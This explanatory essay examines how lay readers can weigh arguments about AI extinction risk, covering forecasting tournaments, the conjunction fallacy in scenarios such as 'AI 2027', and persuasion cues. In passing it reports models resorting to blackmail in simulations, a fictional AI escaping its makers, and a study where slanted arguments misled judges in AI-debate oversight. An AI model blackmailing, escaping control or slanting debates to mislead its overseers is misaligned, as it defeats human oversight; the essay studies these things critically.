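Agreement of 53% fits judges who are right about 62% of the time, and agreement of 68% fits judges who are right 80% of the time. But judges who are right only 20% of the time would also agree 68% of the time, because they would usually make the same mistake. All ten researchers came from two organisations, and people who have learned from the same colleagues may share mistakes, which would raise agreement without making anyone more accurate.

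The recorded discussions show why they disagreed. In 23% of cases they had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave, and in 21% they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Another 9% of disagreements came from not knowing about earlier work, which is where expertise should help most. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal.

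TASTE has no lay comparison group, so it cannot show whether these researchers do better than the public, or by how much. It also tests how well they choose between research proposals, and someone could be good at that but still misjudge the risk of human extinction from AI.

In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing arguments. They hold that people can often judge an argument even when nobody can settle its conclusion, and they rated 951 critiques of positions in ethics, politics, AI safety and other subjects. One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline because Aunt Dahlia believes he does and everything she believes is true.

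The raters gave almost no marks to a plausible-sounding critique that the opening premise already contains a moral claim, because that premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thinks she is mistaken can still accept it. The moral claim comes from the premise that all her beliefs are true. The raters gave nearly full marks to a critique based on this point.

Spotting the difference takes practice in reasoning but no knowledge of AI, so a careful lay reader could do it better than a careless engineer. Cooper and colleagues admit that their ratings are partly subjective. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and the next most active rater did 211, so the standard is largely one careful person's judgement.

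### Long arguments between informed people

If one side in the dispute over AI simply knew more, a long discussion should bring the two sides closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tried this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were a mix of subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people of their own type, then with the other type, and that many spent dozens of hours on it.

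The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

The institute followed this up in April and May 2023 with 22 people it chose because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Forecasting Research Institute) reports that the concerned group initially put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The median participant spent 80 hours on the project in one group and 31 in the other, and each side could summarise the other's arguments, but the two groups barely converged. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*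 (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the institute's journal article on the project.

The size of the gap helps explain why discussion changed views so little. In odds, 0.12% is about 1 to 832 and 20% is 1 to 4, so a consistent sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to move from 0.12% to 20%. Few arguments about the future are that strong, and it would be surprising if one conversation had closed the gap. But at least one group's estimate must have been very inaccurate at the start, and 31 or 80 hours of work did not show which.

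Part of the dispute is about timing. Even some sceptics think there is a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). Someone can accept much of the argument for alarm and still think a catastrophe this century is very unlikely.

Specialists may also be pessimistic because people who think the danger is tiny rarely make a career of studying it. A commenter on the tournament pointed out that 42% of its specialists had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long promoted work on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This is a reason not to take the specialists' average at face value, but it does not show that their arguments are wrong.

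Scientists in other fields are also slow to change their minds, even when they can run an experiment with their opponents. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

The podcast analysis by Koçak and colleagues, first released in December 2025, suggests that the two sides mostly want the same thing, since values made up only 11.1% of their root disagreements about existential risk. Pessimists tend to see AI as something that emerges from training and may develop beyond its makers' understanding, while optimists tend to see it as a designed product without the drives that evolution gave living things. Field found a similar split between respondents who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an uncontrollable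 agent. A reader who holds one of these views will find many of the other side's premises implausible, and answering a single objection will not change that.

### Who has been right so far?

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* provides the best available comparison between specialists and lay people, because it uses real outcomes and includes a sample of the educated public. The public was much less accurate, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, roughly the gap between the 50th percentile and the 3rd. Specialists and superforecasters did about equally well.

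So informed people's demonstrated advantage is in short-term forecasting, on subjects that include hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons. Even there, they did not beat two very simple methods, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. One of Field's respondents rejected an AI scenario for extrapolating from a graph, writing that "anyone with a scientific brain knows that you simply cannot do that." But individual experts in the tournament would have done no worse by extrapolating, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly.

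On AI itself, everybody underestimated progress, and superforecasters did so by more:

| Outcome | Specialists' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

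These four events are not independent, because a model that improves at one of these tests usually improves at the others. Together, they probably favour the specialists' view of AI progress by not much more than a single ratio of between 2 and 4, rather than the ratio of about 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying all four.

The climate questions weaken it further. Specialists predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists were also less accurate than superforecasters on the price of green hydrogen. In both fields, specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. AI specialists may know things about AI that superforecasters don't, or specialists may tend to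 expect fast progress in whatever they study.

The more recent forecasts show less of a divide. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a different panel how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median specialist gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%, so lay people are not always the more alarmed group. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both specialists and superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's impact on society since the previous summer. New events may have moved them more than argument did.

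Specialists' estimates of the worst outcomes depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The median specialist gave a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years. The institute's specialists gave only 1% by 2030, even with rapid progress. The most likely explanation is that "catastrophic" covers much smaller harms in the MIT study, but a reader who sees only the headlines would think one group of experts was ten times as worried as the other.

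In the tournament, the correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero, so lay readers can't settle on an estimate of extinction risk by following the most accurate forecasters. The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that human-level AI exists. Specialists gave that a 9% chance, and superforecasters gave it 1%.

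## Why do details and stories make a claim seem more likely?

A detailed account of how AI destroys humanity, such as the "race" ending of "AI 2027", is less likely to come true than the plain claim that AI will destroy humanity. For the account to be right, the plain claim must be right and so must everything else in the story. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because whenever both happen, A happens. Adding a detail can lower the probability of a story or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. Yet people often judge the longer story more likely, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

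### Linda and the forecasters

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described an invented woman called Linda, who was single and outspoken and had been deeply concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Linda sounds like a feminist and not much like a bank teller, so the second option fits her better, and the students seem to have judged probability by that fit.

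Another test came close to directly measuring whether people can tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Tversky and Kahneman showed students a valid argument, that Linda is more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller because some bank tellers are not feminists, and an invalid one, that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller because she resembles a feminist more. Most students (65%) found the invalid argument more convincing, which is worse than chance. When a different group judged arguments with the same logic about rolls of a die, with no person to picture, 76% chose the valid one.

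Experts in the subject made the error too. When physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood, 91% of the time they ranked an unlikely symptom together with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone.

The experiment closest to "AI 2027" took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of the same suspension together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

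No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. Reading about Poland may have reminded people of a real route to a crisis, in which case the forecasters who saw only the suspension made the mistake, by failing to think of it. The two groups' answers are inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which was worse. Similarly, when someone becomes more worried after reading "AI 2027", it is hard to tell whether they were misled by a good story or had previously underestimated the danger.

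### How much of the effect is wording?

Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule this out by changing the question, and the error rate changed a lot:

| Question | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| Linda: which statement is more probable? | 85% |
| Linda: rate "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" against the feminist bank teller | 57% |
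| Linda: which statement would you bet on? | 56% |
| Linda: rate both statements (graduate students who had taken statistics) | 36% |
| What percentage of men have had a heart attack? What percentage are over 55 and have had one? | 65% |
| The same questions, about numbers out of 100 men | 25% |
| The same, after also estimating how many of the 100 are over 55 | 11% |

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig argued that the word "and" causes the error, because "bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group. Hertwig and Kahneman tested this together in 2001, with mixed results. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people. Some participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and their average answer was 10. Others estimated how many were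 "bank tellers and feminists", and their average was 19. Changing the phrase to "bank tellers and are feminists" raised the average to 20, so the ambiguity of "and" does not explain the error.

The same people did not make the error about James, a rebellious dropout from a bohemian family. They estimated that 18 in 100 people like him were Republicans and 15 were both Republicans and artists. The conjunction fallacy is therefore real, but whether people commit it depends on the story and the question.

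Slowing down sometimes helps. Marshall and Meins (2026), in *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, found that adults who thought aloud made fewer errors when judging people's characters, but not when judging draws of poker chips. Paying people for correct answers also helps a little. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (2023) pooled studies with 3,276 participants and found that payment raised the odds of a correct answer by 40%.

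The easiest remedy is to count cases. A reader of "AI 2027" can imagine 100 possible futures and estimate in how many AI kills almost everyone, and in how many it does so by 2030 with biological weapons. The second number can't be larger than the first, because every future in the second group is also in the first.

### Parts, pictures and trivial details

According to support theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, and describing an event in more detail usually makes it seem more likely. Unlike Linda's feminism, the added details need not narrow the event. "An accident" and "a car crash, a drowning or any other accident" cover the same cases, but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability.

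In one experiment, 32 men with experience of planning searches estimated the probability that a fictional missing person was outside the search area. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left it gave a higher probability than those who first divided up the possibilities inside it, so listing possibilities affected even people experienced in the task. A similar effect has mostly been replicated. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) confirmed that small changes in how a question divides up the possibilities can shift people's estimates, though the effects were weaker than in the original study.

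So people will probably give a higher estimate for "AI causes a catastrophe through a pandemic, a cyberattack, a war or in some other way" than for "AI causes a catastrophe". Adding "through regulation, off switches, cautious companies or in some other way" to "people stay in control" will probably raise that estimate too. A reader who saw both lists could give the two outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

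Picturing an event can have a similar effect. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. The first group then thought a Carter victory more likely than the second group did. One explanation is that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" would appear in four pages of a novel, and the median estimate was 13.4. Another group's median estimate was 4.7 for seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place, although these include all the "ing" words.

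Details can also affect how much people trust the person who gives them. Bell's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* describes a 1989 experiment by Bell and Elizabeth Loftus in which students judged a criminal case with conflicting eyewitnesses. The defence witness said the culprit had dropped either "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". When the prosecution witness admitted not remembering the items, 47% of students gave a guilty verdict after the vague testimony, compared with 6% after the detailed testimony.

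The students probably reasoned that someone who remembered the sweets would also remember the face. But Bell points to an earlier study in which witnesses who identified the culprit correctly had worse memories for such minor details. The effect was not significant when nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items.

Later evidence is mixed. *Effects of Detail in Eyewitness Testimony on Decisions by Mock Jurors* (Heath, Grannemann and colleagues, 1997) found that witnesses who gave details seemed better when the opposing witness gave none. But *The Influence of Perceived Memory and Perceived Confidence of Eyewitnesses* (Jones, 1994) found no effect of trivial detail, and Bell reports four further studies in which it had no significant effect on how honest a witness seemed. *Perceived memory credibility* (Nadel and Simon, 2024) found that details of the event itself made a memory more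 believable than general facts did, but among stories made up only of such details, the least detailed were the most believable.

Debates about AI can resemble the trial with the forgotten sweets. If a forecaster says what will happen month by month and an opponent admits to having no idea, the opponent may seem less informed, even though nobody has witnessed the future and "no idea" may be the accurate answer. This effect can hurt either side. A pessimist who can't say exactly how a superintelligence would win may seem less credible than an optimist who lists the diseases it will cure.

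### Reading "AI 2027"

A detail in a scenario is evidence for the scenario's conclusion only if an author would be more likely to include it if the conclusion were true than if it were false. In "AI 2027", an American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its newest model is working against it, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. An author could invent that vote just as easily if AI were safe, so the vote has a likelihood ratio of 1, which means it adds no support to the argument. The same is true of the company's name and of the chemical spray that triggers the biological weapons.

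Other parts of the scenario do provide evidence. Its authors extrapolate growth in computing power, which readers can compare with measurements. They also claim that AI will speed up AI research, which would make rapid progress more likely. People can investigate this claim at existing companies. Some details look more solid than they are. For example, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model, which together do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. These numbers are the authors' own estimates, so they are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them.

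China's theft of an OpenBrain model is harder to classify. Hackers do steal from companies, but the theft also gives OpenBrain a motive not to stop, because it puts a rival close behind. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive can make a claim seem more likely. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the finding said he had killed the employee to stop the employee talking to the police. OpenBrain's motive is evidence to the extent that real companies would act on it, not because it makes the story easier to follow. The laboratories' refusal to pause in 2023 is some reason to think they would.

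The authors presented the scenario as their best guess, but even the best guess can be very unlikely, just as the most common football score occurs in only a small minority of matches. Saying that events will not unfold exactly like this is therefore a poor objection, because the authors could be wrong about the theft, the vote and the spray but right that AI will kill almost everyone.

### Parables

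*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Soares and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes much of its case through parables. In one, intelligent birds care deeply about having the right number of stones in their nests and struggle to believe that other intelligent creatures might not. The parable illustrates that intelligence does not require any particular values, a point readers can accept without believing the story is true. Whether training actually gives AI systems strange values is a factual question, and the agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests is better evidence about that than any parable.

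Another parable imagines the Aztecs seeing Spanish ships for the first time. The conquest really happened, so it is some evidence that people can lose to weapons they had not imagined. But it is one case, and Yudkowsky and Soares chose it knowing how it ended. The Spanish also had many local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population.

A reader can test a parable by reversing its ending. Suppose frightened islanders burn a strange ship and later learn that it was carrying medicine. If that version is just as convincing, neither ending is evidence about AI, because the author decided who would turn out to be right in both.

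The book also tells a long story about an AI called Sable that escapes from the company that made it. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that real events would not follow the story. The warning is fair, but a reader who has pictured Sable's escape may still consider an escape more likely, just as imagining Carter's victory seems to have made it more believable.

### An optimistic scenario

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote a detailed optimistic scenario in the 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". Amodei predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer and perhaps doubling the human lifespan to 150.

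The essay's best evidence is about how biology advances. Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, often made by the same people, account for much of the progress, which suggests that more talent would produce more discoveries. Biologists can assess that claim. The lifespan figure has weaker support. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, so Amodei considers another doubling "on trend", though he acknowledges that most of the earlier gain came from preventing early deaths. Living to 150 would require slowing ageing, and a fall in child deaths from infections is weak evidence that anyone can do that.

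The list of cures makes the future easier to picture, but each added cure makes the whole list less likely to come true. The essay is also conditional, since Amodei describes what could happen if AI development goes well. Suppose a reader thinks AI development has a 50% chance of going well, and an 80% chance of bringing these cures if it does. The chance of both is then 40%. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely the two are together, so the reader may remember 80%. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also conditional, and a reader who accepts it still has to judge how likely anyone is to build it.

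### What detail is good for

Vague claims avoid these problems but are often worse, because a claim like "AI will change everything" can't be shown to be clearly wrong the way a dated forecast can.

People may punish authors for being this definite. Dodson and Dobolyi (2017), in *Judging guilt and accuracy*, showed 300 people police line-ups in which a witness had picked out a suspect. When highly confident witnesses gave a reason such as "I would never forget him", participants put the chance of guilt at 82% on average. When the reason was a visible feature, such as "I remember his nose", they put it at 69%. Dodson and Dobolyi's explanation is that participants could see that the nose was ordinary but could not check the other claim. A forecast that gives readers something to check deserves some credit, even if they find faults that a vaguer forecast would have hidden.

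Writing out the steps also exposes gaps. "AI takes over and kills everyone" leaves open who would then run the power stations. "AI 2027" had to answer this, so in its scenario AI systems build a robot economy first. A critic can then ask whether anyone could build that many robots by 2030, which is a much better question than whether the idea sounds like science fiction.

A scenario can also show that an outcome is possible. If someone argues that an AI could never get past every human checkpoint, one plausible story in which it does is a good reply. Tversky and Kahneman agree that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that something is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

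### Long chains and many routes

In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky (2007) treats the conjunction fallacy as a warning about predictions and advises readers to feel each extra detail lowering a claim's probability. In *Conjunction Fallacy*, he asks readers to think of their favourite futurist and count the details in that futurist's predictions.

Suppose a scenario needs five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is

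0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A reader who finds every step convincing may finish the story feeling about 80% sure of the ending, when the steps support only 33%.

Yudkowsky later warned about the opposite mistake, the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a modest probability and multiplies them into a tiny number. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination and put his overall chance at 2%. Trump's win doesn't prove that Silver was wrong, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but the method itself has weaknesses.

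One mistake is forgetting that the probabilities are conditional. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's point that when we estimate the probability of a later stage, we must assume that all the earlier ones happened. Trump was a stronger candidate after winning several primaries than he was when Silver assessed him in August. Likewise, if companies have already built superhuman AI without knowing how to control it, later steps towards disaster are probably more likely than they look today. They could also be less likely, for example if early accidents had frightened governments into acting.

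People are also reluctant to give any stage a very high probability. If each of five stages really has a 95% chance, the chance of all five is 77%. A cautious reader who lowers each figure to 80% gets 33%, and one who lowers it to 60% gets 8%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that this mistake may be especially persuasive to people who have read about the conjunction fallacy, because they have learned to distrust long chains of stages.

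In 2021 Carlsmith set out a version of the argument for alarm in six steps and gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Raising both 40% figures to 60% would more than double the result, to about 12%. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Multiplying also gives too low an answer if the stages are not all necessary. Suppose there are three independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 10% chance. The chance that at least one of them leads there is

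1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.27

A reader who considers the routes one at a time may dismiss each as unlikely and conclude that the catastrophe is unlikely too, although its probability is 27%. Seeing the probability of each route may even make the reader's underestimate worse, since experiments have found that people judge an outcome less likely after learning the probability of every route to it. But when Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the original experiments in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, they found that a small group of people who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect.

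Adding up routes can also make the total too high. If all three routes depend on the same failure, such as a company losing control of one model, the total could be as low as 10%. An author can also keep inventing routes. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a total of 65%, but if the true figure for each is 2%, the total is only 18%.

Almost any forecast about AI can take either form. Optimists describe catastrophe as a series of steps that must all happen, as in the argument from checkpoints. Pessimists describe safety this way, since developers must find a way to align AI, every company must use it and governments must stop anyone who refuses. Someone who gives each of five steps to catastrophe an 80% chance gets a 33% chance of catastrophe, and the same calculation with five requirements for safety gives a 33% chance of safety. One of these two outcomes must happen, so their probabilities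 should add up to 100%. They add up to 66%, so at least one of the calculations is wrong.

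## Which features of wording persuade without adding evidence?

Some features of a text can change readers' minds without adding a claim, such as a technical term in place of a plain word, or which side spoke first. A detail in a scenario is different because it is a claim that events can prove wrong.

Psychologists often explain this with the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. According to *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), people who are motivated and able to evaluate a message weigh its content (the "central route"), while everyone else relies on rules of thumb (the "peripheral route"). *Emergent Influence Networks in Good-Faith Online Discussions* (2023) gives the credibility or attractiveness of the source as examples of what people use on the peripheral route. According to *On the Adaptive Psychological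 Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025), the number of arguments can make a case look credible to distracted readers, even if the arguments are superficial.

Lay readers can't always take the central route, which is to judge an argument by its content. Someone may study an essay on AI risk for hours and still have no way to check what it says about training, so they judge its logic by the content and its technical premises by how the author sounds. This makes some sense, because people who use a field's terms correctly probably know more about it than people who don't. A cue like this is evidence as long as it is more common in sound arguments than in unsound ones, but it stops being evidence once people with unsound arguments can produce it just as easily.

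### Slanted debates about detective stories

Some AI researchers hope that people could supervise advanced AI systems by listening to two of them argue, which would work only if true answers are easier to defend than false ones. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using questions with known answers. They had language models write 68 debates about four short detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In one story, Fiona steals a diamond necklace from a bedroom, and her pointed heels dent the carpet. The side arguing for the false answer accuses a colonel with large pockets.

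The people judging the debates had not read the stories, so they depended on the two sides for the facts, as lay readers depend on specialists. Each side described the case, made its accusation and replied to the other. Four debates were neutral, and in the other 64 Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's accusation and reply using one of four devices and changed nothing else. They rewrote the true side as often as the false side, so that they could separate the effect of the device from the effect of being right.

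| Device | What the slanted side did | Shift towards that side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to its opening point as the standard for judging everything else | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Used faulty reasoning, such as a straw man or a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
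| Extra length | Added another reason, with its own supporting facts | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus if they named the right side. Across the four devices combined, judgements moved 8.6 percentage points towards the slanted side, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. No single device had a statistically significant effect, since only about 75 people saw each one, so the experiment doesn't show which devices worked.

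The longer version also gave people more evidence, so those it persuaded may have been responding to the additional reason rather than the length. The other three devices come closer to changing only the wording.

People chose the first speaker 67% of the time when that side's case was slanted, and 50% of the time when the opponent's was. The average effect of 8.6 points is half that gap. In the neutral debates they chose the first speaker 71% of the time, so slanting the first speaker's case brought no visible gain. Nearly all of the effect came from the second speaker, whose share rose from 29% in neutral debates to 50% when that side's case was slanted. Only 72 people judged neutral debates, so this pattern may be due to chance. It's also possible that the devices mainly help a side that would otherwise lose.

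Liu and colleagues also tested each slanted version of the debates on six AI models before showing it to anyone, and kept it only if the slant moved at least one model towards the slanted side and none away from it. The 8.6-point figure is therefore probably higher than ordinary jargon or an ordinary fallacy would produce. But it may be about right for a campaigner or company that tests its material the same way before publishing.

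In the neutral debates, people were right only 51% of the time, although Liu and colleagues cite other experiments in which debate helped. If only the side with the wrong answer used these devices, a shift of 8.6 points would lower accuracy to about 42%, which is worse than chance.

### Does noticing the slant help?

Of the 297 people who read a slanted debate, 88 (30%) could say afterwards which side was slanted. Many people reported bias whether or not it was there, 55% in the slanted debates and 49% in the neutral ones.

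The 88 chose the slanted side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the trick may have protected them from it, but they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

They were also no more accurate, at 52% against 51%. This makes sense, because the true side was the slanted one half the time, so anyone who marks a side down for its style will reject some right answers along with the wrong ones. A reader who learns to distrust jargon in AI safety arguments may likewise become harder to convince without getting better at telling right arguments from wrong ones.

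Confidence and experience did not help either. People who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time, and those who said they knew about the device in their debate followed it as often as those who didn't. People who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, but most of this difference came from the necklace story, where dents in the carpet pointed to the thief. In a story about a missing quarterback, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others.

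The order of the speakers seemed to matter more than any of the four devices. People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the true side always went first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the second pair may just have been harder. In one story from that pair, only 29% of people were right.

There are some signs that order also mattered. On the mystery website that published the stories, where readers see the whole text, the culprit's average lead over the innocent suspect was no smaller in the second pair. The six AI models also did better on the neutral debates in that pair, getting 8 of 12 right compared with 5 of 12 in the first. Four stories are too few to settle whether order mattered. If the effect is real, someone who reads Yudkowsky and Soares before Pinker may end up more worried than someone who reads them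 in the opposite order.

### Irrelevant science

In 2008 the psychologist Deena Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones merely restated the finding. Each kind came either with or without some neuroscience that explained nothing, as described in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*. *Neuroscientific evidence in the courtroom* reports that the irrelevant neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying, but not the good ones, both to untrained adults and to students taking an introductory neuroscience course. People's ratings therefore distinguished less between good and bad explanations when the neuroscience was included.

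Later work by Weisberg found that the effect did not depend on length or jargon. However, *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* notes that people generally prefer longer explanations and explanations that add an empty label. Empty labels are easy to add to arguments about AI. "The model misled its users because of deceptive misalignment" sounds like a diagnosis, but unless the writer explains the term further, it only repeats that the model misled its users. "The model is safe because of its robust safety architecture" has the same fault.

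The evidence that pictures of brain scans persuade people is much weaker. An early experiment suggested that they made scientific claims more convincing, but *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists several studies that failed to replicate this.

Prior beliefs may explain some of the mixed results. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. They judged the study sound and its neuroscience persuasive when the result matched their beliefs, and criticised the same study when it didn't. If technical language about AI works the same way, it may mostly make people surer of what they already thought, whether they believe AI will kill us or think the danger is hype.

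### Easy science

Plain writing can mislead people too. The psychologist Lisa Scharrer and colleagues gave people without medical training arguments for medical claims, written either with many technical terms or with everyday words. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* reports that readers of the easy versions agreed with the claims more, felt more confident in their own judgement and had less desire to consult an expert. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* reviews a decade of studies with similar results. Warning people that a topic was complex and controversial reduced the effect but did not remove it.

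It is reasonable to be more convinced by an argument you can follow than by one you can't. The mistake is in the extra confidence. Both versions dealt with the same medical question, and replacing the technical terms did not help readers find out whether the premises were true. A reader can understand every sentence of a clear essay on why a superintelligent AI would resist being switched off, or on why engineers could always pull the plug, without being able to tell whether it is right.

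These results seem to conflict with the idea that jargon persuades. Liu and colleagues' forensic terms may have been added to facts that people could follow anyway, whereas the medical terms made the argument hard to follow. The effect of jargon in Liu and colleagues' experiment may also have been due to chance. In either case, neither jargon nor plain language is a reliable sign that an argument is sound.

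### Statements that sound more general than they are

"Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" does not specify how many statins, in which patients or by how much. Linguists call statements like this generics. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 18 research conclusions to 192 lay people and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Each conclusion appeared as a generic, in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was on five-point scales.

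Compared with psychologists and biomedical researchers, lay people thought the generics applied more widely (by 0.32 and 0.48 points respectively) and found them more credible (by more than 0.2 points in both cases). Scientists from other fields did not differ clearly from lay people, so the specialists' caution may come from knowing how studies in their own field go wrong rather than from scientific training in general. The gap does not show that the specialists were right, because Peters and colleagues did not check how far each finding applied.

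Findings about AI are often summarised in general statements that omit the conditions behind them. Reports of models that resorted to blackmail in simulations easily become "AI models blackmail people", which leaves out which models did so, how often, and what the researchers had set up. The more reassuring "AI models refuse dangerous requests" leaves out the requests they didn't refuse. Lay readers may not know that there are missing conditions, which a specialist probably fills in without thinking.

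In this experiment, hedging a conclusion made it less credible, while putting it in the past tense made it seem narrower but very slightly more credible. Chatbots were less cautious than either group of people. ChatGPT-5 rated generics (unqualified generalisations) about one point more credible than lay people did. It chose the generic as the best way to report a finding 52% of the time, while only 6% of the human participants chose it. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise AI safety research may therefore get bolder claims than the researchers made.

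### The number of claims

The largest experiments on persuasion by AI suggest that the amount of information matters more than style. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to language models that argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The models used one of several strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the person's moral values. Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could.

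Persuasion rose with claim density, the number of checkable factual claims in a message or conversation. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people worry about, added less than one point.

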